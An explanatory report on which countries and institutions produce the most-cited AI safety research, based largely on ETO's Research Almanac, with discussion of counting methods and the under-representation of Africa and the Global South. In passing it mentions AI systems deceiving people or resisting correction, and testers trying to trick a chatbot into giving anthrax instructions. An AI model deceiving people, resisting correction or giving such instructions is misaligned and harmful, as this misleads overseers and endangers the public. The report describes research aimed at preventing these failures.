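# Where the most-cited AI safety research comes from, and why Africa and the Global South are under-represented

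## What is being counted when AI safety research is compared across countries?

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. The field is young, with no single journal or agreed boundary, and its researchers work in universities, companies, government institutes and small independent groups. Published counts show that a few countries, led by the United States and China, produce most of the field's widely cited papers, and that no African country is among the ten largest producers. Interpreting such a ranking requires knowing which papers were counted as safety research, which of those were considered widely cited, and how papers with authors in more than one country were credited.

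### What the field covers

Much AI safety research is technical. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A common method is to have people compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the ones they prefer. Interpretability research examines the computations between a model's input and output to explain why the model behaves as it does. Robustness research tests whether a system keeps working when its inputs change, for instance when an attacker slightly alters an image to make the system misread it. Evaluation measures what a model can do, including things it should not do, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

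*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) also describes scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems with more expertise than their supervisors. In one proposal, called debate, a system defends its answer against a second system, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have checked the answer alone judges which system won.

Other work deals with misuse, meaning people using AI to do harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a statement with more than 100 contributors. Its priorities include harder tests of AI's hacking abilities and filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data.

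### Broad and narrow definitions

Researchers disagree about how much further the field extends. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That includes both a study of bias in a hiring algorithm and a study of whether a model could help terrorists. They admit that many people in the field do not use the term this way. In practice, "safety" often means catastrophic risks from future systems, and work on bias, privacy or misinformation is treated as marginal or left out.

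Much of that marginal work comes from AI ethics, a neighbouring community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and transparency. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the two communities differ in their methods, histories and institutions, and exchange few ideas.

Published AI safety research covers more than catastrophic risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI agent would let people correct it. Some of this pattern must come from the search, since "robust" was a search term and the review left out the online forums where parts of the field publish. Still, a count of all the kinds of work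 in these papers will cover a different population of researchers from a count of work on advanced AI alone.

Narrow definitions centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, covers only these systems and the risks that arise from their most advanced abilities. Casper and colleagues include a wider range of general-purpose AI but exclude policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

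In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) define AI safety differently, as a social as well as a technical matter that covers serious threats from AI to people and the environment. The risks they list for Africa include faked election material, job losses and climate harm from computing.

### How the Research Almanac finds safety papers

The main public source for country counts is the Research Almanac, an online dashboard that the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University maintains. ETO counts a paper as AI safety research when its main subject is getting AI systems to do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. This deliberately broad definition includes robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias, the monitoring of AI systems, and methods for building a specific notion of fairness into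 a system. ETO warns readers with a narrower interest, such as the long-term dangers of AI, that the figures may not reflect the research they have in mind.

ETO's definition of AI safety research usually excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness is, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, surveys of AI researchers, and research agendas. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify. The definition also excludes research on indirect effects, such as ETO's example of an article on how the large-scale use of AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government.

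These exclusions affect how African research is counted. The paper by Segun and colleagues would probably not count as AI safety research under ETO's rules, because it is both an agenda and a policy paper. Studies of job losses or of computing's effects on the climate might not be directly enough about safety to count. The Almanac's totals cannot show how much African work is left out for such reasons.

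ETO applies the definition with software because the scientific literature is too large to classify by hand. ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying data describes the steps. The process starts with the Merged Academic Corpus, which holds records of more than 280 million scholarly articles from five databases, including OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The corpus covers preprints and working papers as well as journal articles. Software removes the duplicates, and then a first model picks out the articles about AI. ETO trained this model on papers that their authors and editors had already tagged by subject.

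A second model then searches the AI articles for safety research. To build it, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Colleagues independently marked 256 of the same articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. That is a modest rate for people working from the same written definition, which suggests that the boundary of safety research is blurred.

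The staff then wrote 83 labelling rules, most based on keywords and similar clues. They ran the rules over the marked articles and another 15,000 unmarked ones, and trained a statistical classifier on the results. In testing, about 73% of the articles the classifier flagged were ones people had marked as safety research, and it found about 80% of all the articles people had marked, so the totals are estimates.

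The Almanac also includes only articles with an English title or abstract, so it leaves out papers published entirely in another language, such as French or Portuguese. For this reason, ETO advises particular care with the figures for China. The current edition covers research from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

### Which articles are "top-cited"

A citation is a mention of one paper in the reference list of another. Papers gather citations over time, so a raw total would favour older papers. The Almanac therefore ranks papers within their year of publication. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a summary of an earlier edition, defines the top-cited AI safety articles as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year.

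Safety articles are classed as top-cited by comparison with other safety articles, not AI articles in general. The country counts and percentages in ETO's Almanac support this, since they imply about 56,000 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, of which about 5,500, or one in ten, were top-cited. In the earlier edition, safety articles averaged 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles overall, so more than a tenth of safety articles would probably have qualified if they had been compared with all AI articles.

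Citations show how much attention other authors have given a paper. An excellent paper on a problem that concerns only a few countries may still have few people likely to cite it.

### How a paper gets its country

Suppose four people write a paper together, three at universities in the United States and one at a university in Kenya. Under full counting, each country on the paper receives one whole credit, however many of the authors work there. Under fractional counting, the countries share a single credit. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, distinguish several ways of dividing it. Two of them, applied to the four-author paper, give these results:

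| Counting rule | United States | Kenya | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional, equal weight per author | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fractional, equal weight per country | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Waltman and van Eck generally prefer to divide credit by author, or by the addresses that authors list. They reason that if nine of ten authors work in one place, that place probably did most of the work, which an even split between two places would hide. Dividing by author also works for people who hold two posts. If the author in Kenya also listed an American university, that person's quarter would be split between the two countries, so Kenya would get 0.125 and the United States 0.875, while full counting would still give each country one.

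The Almanac uses full counting. In an example from ETO's *Documentation* for the dashboard, a paper with two authors at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. The countries' totals therefore add up to more than the number of papers. Full counting also makes a country whose researchers mostly join larger foreign teams look stronger than it would under fractional counting. For example, ten papers that each had one author in Kenya and three in other countries would give Kenya 10 credits under full counting and 2.5 under fractional counting by author.

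Both methods are valid, but they measure different things. According to NCSES, the statistical centre of the US National Science Foundation, full counting shows how many papers a country took part in. Fractional counting estimates how much of the work the country did. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), an official American survey of research, uses fractional counting for each country's output and full counting for international collaboration, and warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

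### Workplace and origin

All of these methods assign an author to the country of the institution listed on the paper (the affiliation country), regardless of nationality or birthplace. ETO gives the example of an imaginary Professor Smith, born and raised in Chicago, whose papers count for the United States while she works in Texas and for Japan after she moves to Tokyo. Her older papers still count for the United States. Similarly, a Nigerian researcher at a Canadian university adds to Canada's total, and a German researcher at a university in Nairobi adds to Kenya's.

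Researchers may be affiliated with institutions outside the region they come from. The agenda paper by Segun and colleagues describes its authors as researchers and practitioners from Africa, but four of the 25 list the universities of Oxford, Cambridge or Luxembourg as affiliations. If a count by affiliation included the paper, it would credit the United Kingdom and Luxembourg as well as the African countries.

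A small total for a country may therefore mean that few people from there do safety research, or that those who do have left, and affiliation data cannot distinguish the two. Affiliation is a better guide to where the work took place, though the National Science Board notes exceptions, such as honorary posts and authors who have moved. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), a common source for AI research as a whole, uses the same rule and the same corpus.

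### What "Global South" includes

The term "Global South" refers loosely to the poorer and formerly colonised parts of the world, but it has no fixed list of members. The agency UN Trade and Development includes Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia (except Israel, Japan and South Korea), and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand). This definition includes both China and wealthy Singapore.

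Whether China belongs to the Global South is disputed. India hosted a Global South summit in 2023 without China, while a Chinese government paper of June 2026 called China a "natural member". *One Label, Two Languages and Three Fronts* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls "Global South" one of the most contested terms in international politics.

Counts of AI safety research from the Global South depend heavily on which countries the term includes. The Almanac credits China with 6,772 safety articles published between 2019 and 2024, and India with 2,327. No other country among its ten largest producers belongs to the Global South under the UN agency's definition. Excluding China reduces the two countries' combined credits by about three quarters. The reduction is larger among top-cited articles, where China has 916 credits, Singapore 165 and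 India 100, so the total falls from 1,181 to 265. If Singapore is also excluded because it is rich, only India's 100 credits remain from the top ten.

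## Which countries produce the most-cited AI safety research?

The United States produces the most, followed by China. Researchers at American institutions contributed to 30% of the top-cited AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, and researchers at Chinese institutions to 16%. The United Kingdom was third with 6%.

These figures come from ETO's Research Almanac, which lists the ten countries with the most safety articles and the ten with the most top-cited ones. Eight countries are on both lists. France and Japan are only on the first, and Singapore and South Korea are only on the second. A country missing from a list cannot have more articles than the country in tenth place, so the table below gives a maximum where the exact figure is missing.

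| Country | Safety articles | Share of all safety articles | Top-cited articles | Share of all top-cited articles | Top-cited as a share of the country's safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 916 | 16% | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 313 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 264 | 5% | 10.2% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 230 | 4% | 19.4% |
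| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 209 | 4% | 14.1% |
| Singapore | at most 931 | under 2% | 165 | 3% | at least 17.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 100 | 2% | 4.3% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 100 | 2% | 9.6% |
| South Korea | at most 931 | under 2% | 99 | 2% | at least 10.6% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | at most 99 | under 2% | at most 8.5% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | at most 99 | under 2% | at most 10.6% |

Together, the United States and China contributed to less than 46% of the top-cited articles. Their individual shares add up to 46%, but that sum double-counts articles with authors in both countries.

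The United States leads China in top-cited AI safety articles mostly because it produces more safety articles overall. It has 1.75 times as many safety articles as China and 1.79 times as many top-cited ones, so an American article is only slightly more likely to be top-cited than a Chinese one.

China is also catching up in volume. Its safety output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew by 66%. Over the whole period, China produced 57% as many safety articles as the United States. If both countries grew steadily, China would have produced between 75% and 85% as many in 2024 alone. ETO's *Research Almanac* was last updated on 11 August 2026, but its safety figures end in 2024. The American share of top-cited articles was higher in earlier editions, at 58% in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022.

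### How often a country's articles are top-cited

The benchmark for the last column of the table is 10%, because one in ten safety articles from each year is top-cited by definition. If citations had nothing to do with country, about 10% of every country's articles would be top-cited. *Impact Indicators*, a guide from Clarivate, which sells citation data, applies the same reasoning to the top 1% of papers and rates a group with exactly 1% of its papers in that category as performing at the world average.

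The United States and China are both above the benchmark, and the difference between them is too small to mean much. CWTS, a research centre at Leiden University, gives ranges in its university ranking to show how much such a rate could easily change with a different set of papers (*Indicators*, 2025). For the Almanac's figures, a standard approximation gives overlapping ranges of 13.3% to 14.5% for the United States and 12.7% to 14.3% for China. Germany and Italy are close enough to 10% to count as average.

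More of the listed countries are above 10% than below it, partly because of full counting. In a hypothetical field, two countries write all 100 papers, ten of which are top-cited. Each country writes 45 papers alone, three of them top-cited, and they write ten together, four of them top-cited. Full counting gives each country 55 papers, seven of them top-cited, so both have a rate of 12.7%, above the field's average of 10%. Fractional counting gives each country 50 papers and five top-cited ones, or exactly 10%. Waltman and van Eck conclude from this kind of distortion that full counting cannot give a proper comparison with a field's average.

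Articles with no recorded country may add to the effect. ETO includes them in the total for the field but may leave them out of the country figures. If they attract few citations, more than 10% of the articles with a recorded country will be top-cited.

Australia's rate of 19.4% is too high for chance to explain. Australian researchers may write an unusually large share of their safety papers with foreign colleagues, or they may work on topics that attract many citations. Topic could affect the rate because the Almanac compares all safety articles from a year with one another, whether they deal with explaining medical software or with attacks on chatbots. CWTS instead compares papers only with others on similar subjects, using about 4,500 small fields of science. The Almanac's public tables don't include each country's share of joint papers or mix of topics, so they don't show whether either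 explanation holds for Australia or for Singapore, which also has a high rate.

India has the fifth-largest output of safety articles but a top-cited rate of only 4.3%. It has 100 top-cited articles, but at the average rate it would have about 233, slightly more than Australia. Indian output grew almost sixteenfold between 2019 and 2024, so many of its articles have had little time to collect citations. That helps explain why Indian safety articles average 13 citations each, against 48 for American ones. It does not explain the low top-cited rate, which is already adjusted for article age. Citation totals alone don't show why Indian articles are cited less than articles of the same age from elsewhere.

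Average citations are a poor guide to a typical article, because about two thirds of citations to American safety articles go to the 14% that are top-cited. Outside the top-cited group, American articles average about 18 citations and Chinese articles about 14.

### Universities and companies

Seven of the ten organisations with the most top-cited articles are in the United States, two are in China and one is in Singapore.

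| Organisation | Country | Safety articles | Top-cited articles | Top-cited as a share of its safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 145 | 25% |
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 | 126 | 20% |
| Google | United States | 363 | 119 | 33% |
| Stanford University | United States | 445 | 93 | 21% |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 | 87 | 21% |
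| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States | 452 | 86 | 19% |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 86 | 26% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 83 | 17% |
| Nanyang Technological University | Singapore | at most 326 | 75 | at least 23% |
| University of Washington | United States | at most 326 | 73 | at least 22% |

A few of these organisations have more top-cited safety articles than some countries. Google has more than India, despite having less than a sixth as many safety articles in total. Tsinghua University in Beijing has more than Italy. Nanyang accounts for 75 of Singapore's 165 top-cited safety articles, which suggests that Singapore's high position depends heavily on one university.

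Even so, the ten leading organisations in the table contributed to at most 18% of top-cited safety articles. The ten with the largest total output, a slightly different group that includes Georgia Tech and the Technical University of Munich, contributed to at most 8% of all safety articles. Widely cited work is therefore more concentrated than the field as a whole, but hundreds of other institutions must also contribute to it.

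The ten companies with the most safety articles under ETO's broad definition together contributed to about 3% of such articles at most, a smaller share than their prominence in AI might suggest. Google and Microsoft rank highest, followed by IBM (241 articles), Amazon (194) and the Chinese company Tencent (162). The other five are Alibaba, Meta, the German engineering company Robert Bosch, Nvidia and Baidu.

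OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced AI models, are not on the company list, so neither can have more articles than Baidu, which is tenth with 76. Both are much younger and smaller than Google or Microsoft. ETO also warns that companies may never publish some of their research, and it cannot tell how much is missing.

Companies account for a larger share of safety research under a narrower definition. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked only at generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and compared a set of companies with a set of academic institutions. Under fractional counting, the companies accounted for 255 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, or 37% of the combined total, and the academic institutions for 438. The companies' work was mostly on testing and alignment. The percentage applies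 only to the organisations in the comparison, but it suggests that the Almanac's country shares might also change if ETO counted only research on the newest kinds of AI.

China owes its place in the rankings to universities, a state academy and large companies. Independent safety organisations, which are common in the United States and Britain, barely exist there. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology, reports that such groups have almost no money, partly because China's rules on charity make independent organisations hard to fund. Technical safety research in China is nevertheless growing. The Almanac's total for China includes work done outside AI safety organisations, such as a university engineer's work on making image recognition more reliable.

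### London as a research centre

The United Kingdom has the third-largest number of top-cited safety articles, and much of its recent investment in the field has gone to London, home of the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), originally from the New York Times, describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. The article reports that the institute employs former OpenAI and Google staff and is becoming a model for other governments. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for the equivalent American agency.

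Private organisations have also chosen London. Apollo Research, a start-up based there, studies whether AI systems deceive people (CEPA, *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*). OpenAI plans to make London its largest research centre outside San Francisco, and its work there will include making models safe, according to ITPro's *'A huge vote of confidence'*. In October 2026 Nvidia announced a $250 million investment in British AI safety research. *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reported concerns that the money could make Britain more reliant on American technology.

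Little of this activity can have affected the Almanac's British figures, because the government founded the institute only in late 2023 and the OpenAI and Nvidia plans came after the period the data covers. Budgets and new offices also don't measure how often research is cited. No British organisation ranks in the top ten for safety articles or for top-cited ones, so the country's 313 top-cited articles must come from several institutions with at most 73 each.

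The country figures may also understate research in London. ETO assigns each organisation a country, using an international registry where possible, and lists Google as American. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. A paper from a London office could count for the United States if it lists only the American parent company. The same could happen to papers from any multinational company's laboratory outside its home country.

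### Counts from other sources

A separate study of research on bias in AI, a subject that ETO's definition of safety includes, also puts the United States first, by a wider margin. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers. Its authors, most of whom work at a research centre in Nepal, searched several academic databases, added papers from a leading fairness conference, and checked each paper's relevance by hand. American institutions contributed to 389 of the papers (56%), British institutions to 79, Chinese and German institutions to 60 each, Italian institutions to 27 and Indian institutions to 25.

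A country's overall rank in safety research can hide large differences between topics. China, for example, supplied about 19% of author contributions to research on bias in language models but only 1.5% to general fairness research, which develops definitions and methods for many kinds of AI. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford contributed most to general fairness research, and all three are also near the top of the Almanac's list.

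More recent figures suggest that China may have overtaken the United States in the number of papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers at six major conferences on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. China's count rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while the United States' count fell from 788 to 394. Singapore had 112 papers in 2025 and the United Kingdom 103. The United States still leads for 2019 to 2025 combined.

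Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications. The reversal calls for some caution, though, because the American count halved in a single year while the total number of responsible AI papers rose by 19%. The count also covers papers accepted by the conferences, not citations, and it is too early to know which of the 2025 papers researchers will cite most.

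The Almanac's end date matters because the field has grown quickly since. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva defined safety more narrowly than ETO, focusing on highly capable systems. Roughly 1,300 of the 2,182 papers that met this definition appeared in 2025, so more than half of this research is too recent for the Almanac's country rankings.

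### Countries outside the top ten

No African or Latin American country is on either of the Almanac's country lists, so each has at most 931 safety articles (about 1.7% of the total) and at most 99 top-cited ones (about 1.8%). None of them had more than 29 of the 1,521 responsible AI papers in the 2025 conference count, where Italy placed tenth with 29.

These limits apply to single countries, so a whole continent's total could be much higher. Hypothetically, if ten African countries had 90 top-cited articles each, they would have 900 credits between them, almost as many as China, but none would appear on the list. An unlisted country's real total could be anywhere from zero up to the limit.

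The top-ten lists also leave out a large part of the field. The ten largest producers have 31,796 credits among about 56,000 safety articles, so at least 24,000 articles, or more than 40%, have no recorded author in any of those countries. At least a quarter of top-cited articles have no recorded author in the ten leading countries. Some of the omitted articles come from smaller producers, including other European countries, and others have no country information. The lists do not show how many belong to each group.

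## Is AI safety research more concentrated than AI research as a whole?

AI safety research is not clearly more concentrated than AI research as a whole. In the Research Almanac's figures for 2019 to 2024, the leading country in safety research contributed to 21% of articles, while the leading country in AI research as a whole contributed to 25%. The two fields differ more in which country leads, with China producing the most AI research and the United States the most AI safety research.

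ETO's figures for all AI research come from the same corpus as its safety figures, cover the same years and use the same full counting. They imply a total of about 1.84 million AI articles, about 3% of them on safety. The last column of the table gives each country's safety intensity, which is the share of its AI articles that are on safety.

| Country | AI articles | Share of all AI articles | Top-cited AI articles | Share of top-cited AI articles | Safety intensity |
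|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 459,932 | 25% | 59,577 | 33% | 1.5% |
| United States | 261,681 | 14% | 43,026 | 24% | 4.5% |
| India | 186,797 | 10% | 11,448 | 6% | 1.2% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 4% | 14,042 | 8% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 4% | 8,562 | 5% | 3.9% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 3% | at most 5,198 | at most 3% | 1.6% |
| South Korea | 47,772 | 3% | 6,908 | 4% | under 2% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 2% | 7,133 | 4% | 3.4% |
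| Italy | 42,216 | 2% | 5,533 | 3% | 2.5% |
| France | 40,424 | 2% | at most 5,198 | at most 3% | 2.9% |

Australia (8,212) and Saudi Arabia (5,198) are also among the ten countries with the most top-cited AI articles, in place of Japan and France.

China's lead in AI research shrinks as the citation threshold rises. China has 1.76 times as many AI articles as the United States but only 1.38 times as many top-cited ones. Stanford HAI found that 46 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 had American authors and 41 had Chinese authors. The American lead in this group has narrowed since 2021, when the figures were 64 and 33.

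India ranks third in number of AI articles, but only 6.1% of them are top-cited, compared with a benchmark of 10%. For its AI safety articles, the share is 4.3%. Most of the citation shortfall in Indian safety research therefore reflects a shortfall across Indian AI research in general.

### What safety intensity measures

Safety makes up a larger share of AI research in the United States than in any of the other nine countries, about three times the share in China and almost four times the share in India. If China's share matched the American one, China would have about 20,800 safety articles instead of 6,772, and would lead in safety research as well as in AI research overall.

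Intensity is a proportion, so it doesn't measure the amount of research. Germany's intensity is more than twice China's, but China has 2.6 times as many safety articles.

It is also an average over six years in which some countries changed quickly. According to ETO, safety output grew by 1,481% in India and 66% in the United States between 2019 and 2024. Total AI output grew by 212% in India and 35% in the United States in that time. India's safety intensity was therefore about five times as high in 2024 as in 2019, while the American figure rose by about a quarter.

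If output grew at a steady rate, India published about 65 safety articles in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024, and its intensity rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. On the same assumption, China's intensity rose from 0.9% to 1.9% and the United States' from 4.0% to 5.0%. India and China were still well behind the United States in 2024, but by less than their six-year averages suggest.

### Intensity and national priorities

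A country's safety intensity could be low because its researchers and funders care little about safety, or because it does a lot of other AI research. State Grid, China's state-owned electricity company, has 1,834 AI articles in the Almanac, more than Meta or Nvidia. Each one that isn't about safety lowers China's safety intensity without reducing the amount of safety research China does. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, found that Chinese researchers focused more than Americans on robotics and especially on computer vision.

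Intensity also varies widely within countries:

| Organisation | Country | AI articles | Safety intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 2,673 | 9.0% |
| Google | United States | 4,575 | 7.9% |
| Microsoft | United States | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| Nvidia | United States | 1,614 | 5.1% |
| Tencent | China | 3,410 | 4.8% |
| Baidu | China | 1,809 | 4.2% |
| Tsinghua University | China | 14,290 | 4.1% |
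| Alibaba | China | 3,663 | 3.4% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 25,877 | 1.9% |

All five Chinese organisations in the table are above China's national figure of 1.5%, and Tencent is slightly above the American figure. Much of the gap between the two countries must therefore come from the many other Chinese institutions that publish AI research. A national average like this is poor evidence of what a country's leading laboratories consider important.

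A country's intensity also depends on how safety is defined, because research that fits ETO's definition counts even if the researchers don't call it safety. This may raise Germany's intensity. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) found that Europe specialises in explainable AI, which the Almanac counts as safety research. A German engineer who makes a medical model easier to interpret may not think of the work as AI safety.

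Intensity shows where safety is a larger or smaller part of published AI research, under one definition. Evidence about priorities would have to come from budgets, grant calls or surveys of researchers.

### Ratios between countries

An article with no recorded country still counts in the Almanac's total for the field, so missing country data lowers every country's share. Suppose a field has 100 articles, 40 from the United States and 20 from India. If a quarter of each country's articles have no recorded country, the American share falls from 40% to 30% and the Indian share from 20% to 15%. The ratio stays at one Indian article for every two American ones. Ratios between countries are therefore safer than shares for comparing two fields, as long as country data is missing at similar rates for both countries.

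This table gives each country's number of articles for every American one:

| Country | All AI articles | Safety articles | Top-cited AI articles | Top-cited safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.76 | 0.57 | 1.38 | 0.56 |
| India | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| United Kingdom | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Germany | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| South Korea | 0.18 | at most 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
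| Canada | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Italy | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Every country in the table is further behind the United States in AI safety research than in AI research as a whole. The difference is small for Germany and Canada and large for China, India and South Korea.

Missing affiliations are unlikely to explain the drop for India. India has 2,327 safety articles and would need about 8,400 to match its ratio in AI as a whole. For missing affiliations to explain that gap, the Almanac would have to lack the country for more than 70% of Indian safety articles while recording it normally for American safety articles and for the rest of Indian AI research.

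The United States does not have this lead in every branch of AI either. According to ETO, China accounts for 19% of articles on autonomy and the United States for 18%, and each has about 26% of the top-cited articles.

### Checks against conferences

The Almanac's AI figures cover everything from major advances to minor applications. NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences, are much more selective. ICLR accepted 27% of submissions in 2026.

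Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authors in China and 9,058 in the United States, a ratio of 1.33 to 1. That is close to the Almanac's ratio of 1.38 for top-cited AI articles.

Estimates for ICLR 2026 vary more. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) puts Chinese institutions at about 40% of author affiliations on poster papers and American ones at about 30%. For the 4% of papers chosen for oral presentation, these shares are reversed. Ling's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* reports a separate analysis of the 50 institutions that contributed most, with 44% for mainland China, 32% for the United States and 7.7% for Hong Kong. The poster shares and Ling's figures imply China-to-US ratios of 1.3 to 1.4. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* implies a ratio of about 2.2, with 11,395 authors in China and 5,251 in the United States, though its count may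 include authors whose papers were rejected.

These sources use different methods, and AI World's method also varies by conference. For NeurIPS 2025, its researchers took affiliations from authors' profiles on the conference's review website, so one person could count for both a university and a company (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025, *From Beijing to San Francisco*). For ICLR 2026, they used the affiliations printed on the papers. All the counts for these two conferences still put China ahead overall, as the Almanac does.

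The conference figures differ from the Almanac's for India. India is not among the eight countries with the most authors at either conference, so it had at most 455 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and 349 at ICLR 2026, or 0.05 and 0.07 for every American author. The Almanac's ratio for top-cited safety articles is about the same, at 0.06.

Whether India is under-represented in safety research depends on the comparison. Its safety output is small relative to its very large output of AI articles, but its share of top-cited safety work roughly matches its presence at selective conferences. If safety researchers mostly come from the same groups that publish at NeurIPS and ICLR, that share may be small for reasons that have little to do with safety. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

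After a recent reversal in Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers, China had 2.06 for every American one in 2025, well above its ratio to the US among all NeurIPS authors that year. If the reversal holds up, China no longer does less of this work at the leading conferences than its overall presence there would predict.

### A check with fractional counting

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses fractional counting, with OpenAlex data obtained through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

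| Share of AI publications | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (mainland) | 4.9% | 28.7% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 27.6% | 14.9% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| European Union (27 countries) | 29.5% | 23.0% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| India | 1.1% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

The Almanac's shares for 2019 to 2024 (25% for China, 14% for the United States and 10% for India) are reasonably consistent with the figures for 2020 and 2025, so China's lead in AI research is not due to full counting.

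The two sources are not fully independent, because the Almanac's corpus also draws on OpenAlex. Hung's shares cover only the roughly 51% of papers with a known affiliation, and only papers that OpenAlex tags as AI or machine learning. The figures for 2025 are provisional.

Hung also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to study markets. It is the sum of the squares of the participants' percentage shares. The index is 1,000 when ten countries have equal shares and 10,000 when one country produces everything. Among the 11 countries and the European Union in the study, the index was lowest in 2016 and highest in 2024 and 2025. Almost all of the rise came from China's growing share, since the United States and the European Union both lost share.

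The same index allows a fair comparison of the two fields in the Almanac when it is calculated from shares of the ten leading countries' combined credits, which leaves out articles with no recorded country. It is about 2,040 for all AI articles and 2,090 for safety articles, which is practically the same. For top-cited articles, it is 2,090 for AI as a whole and 2,370 for safety. Within these ten countries, widely cited safety research is therefore somewhat more concentrated, mainly because the United States is so far ahead of China.

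### The leading country, the top ten and the rest

AI safety research is slightly less concentrated than AI research as a whole when measured by the leading country's share of top-cited articles. The United States contributed to 30% of top-cited safety articles, while China contributed to 33% of top-cited AI articles. Among all articles, the leading country contributed to about 1.75 times as many as the runner-up in both fields. Among top-cited articles, the leader's advantage was larger in safety, at 1.79 times the runner-up's total, compared with 1.38 times in AI as a whole.

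This result is recent. In the Almanac's edition covering 2017 to 2022, ETO reported that American authors contributed to 40% of safety articles, while China, the leader in AI as a whole, had 25% of AI articles. The United States led both fields among top-cited articles, with 58% in safety and 36% in AI. Safety was clearly the more concentrated field on those figures. In a later edition, ETO put the American share at 30% of safety articles and 44% of top-cited ones. The first and latest editions have four years in common, so new research alone can't easily explain the fall in the American share of safety articles from 40% to 21%. Changes in the underlying data probably contributed.

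The ten leading countries together also appear to have a smaller share of safety research than of AI research as a whole. Their credits equal 57% of all safety articles and 70% of all AI articles, or 73% and 94% among top-cited articles. Counting joint articles more than once could raise the AI figures, and missing country records could lower the safety figures. If every AI article had a recorded country and about a fifth of safety articles did not, the gap between 57% and 70% would disappear. An even larger share of records is missing in Stanford HAI's own data on AI publications, where 39% of those from 2024 have no known country.

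Missing country records do seem to affect the comparison. Subtracting the credits of the ten largest AI producers from both totals leaves about 24,000 safety articles and 556,000 AI articles, a safety intensity of about 4.4%. That is almost as high as the American figure and well above the British one. Some smaller countries may well specialise in safety, but it would be surprising if the rest of the world did so on average. A simpler explanation is that safety articles lack a recorded country more often than other AI articles do.

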